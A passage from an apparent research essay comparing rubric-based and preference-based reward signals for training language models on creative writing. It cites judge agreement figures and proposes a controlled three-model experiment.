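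The opposing view is that a preference between two whole texts carries information that no list of criteria contains. RLMR's checklist-only run supports this view, although its checklist covered only the user's explicit requirements, not the quality of the prose. Outside fiction, the legal tasks in JudgmentBench also support it, as do the medical answers that judges in Mahmoud and colleagues' study preferred when given the rubric and rejected without it.

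Neither side has a judge that reliably predicts which piece of writing people will prefer. On Jia and colleagues' pairs of texts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the recorded preference 53.0% of the time for creative writing and 46.8% for everyday writing such as text messages. Random guessing would score 50%. The same model scored 84.2% on RewardBench, which covers more general questions. Jia and colleagues' own judge scored 57.5% on creative writing and 54.8% on everyday writing, and their preference reward model scored 64.7% and 62.8%.

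The figures may be this low because the judges miss what readers respond to, or because readers disagree so much that nobody could do much better. If the judges are the problem, more human comparisons should help. The preference reward model trained on far more pairs and did better, which suggests that they do. If readers disagree that much, no single score will represent them, whether it comes from a rubric or from comparisons. A publisher who wants restrained prose can at least write that into a rubric, whereas a reward model trained on 200,000 comparisons learns the average taste of its annotators.

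It also matters when someone writes the criteria. A reader who prefers the story about the pen can often explain why afterwards, for example because the keeper's loneliness comes through without anyone naming it. The same reader could not have listed that reason before reading the story, and using it as a criterion for the next lighthouse story would reward imitations. Writing-Zero's judge also writes its principles after reading the responses, which may be why they were useful in training even though the judge predicted preferences less well than the preference reward model.

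A direct test would train three copies of the same model, one on a fixed rubric of literary qualities, one on criteria written for each pair of texts, and one on preferences alone. Readers who didn't know which model wrote which story would then compare several stories from each, so that they could also notice repetition, such as the same character name recurring. Until someone runs this test, RLMR's approach is the most defensible choice for a developer. It uses a checklist to enforce requirements such as a word limit or a named character, a comparison of whole texts to decide which story is better, and a veto to remove self-praise.
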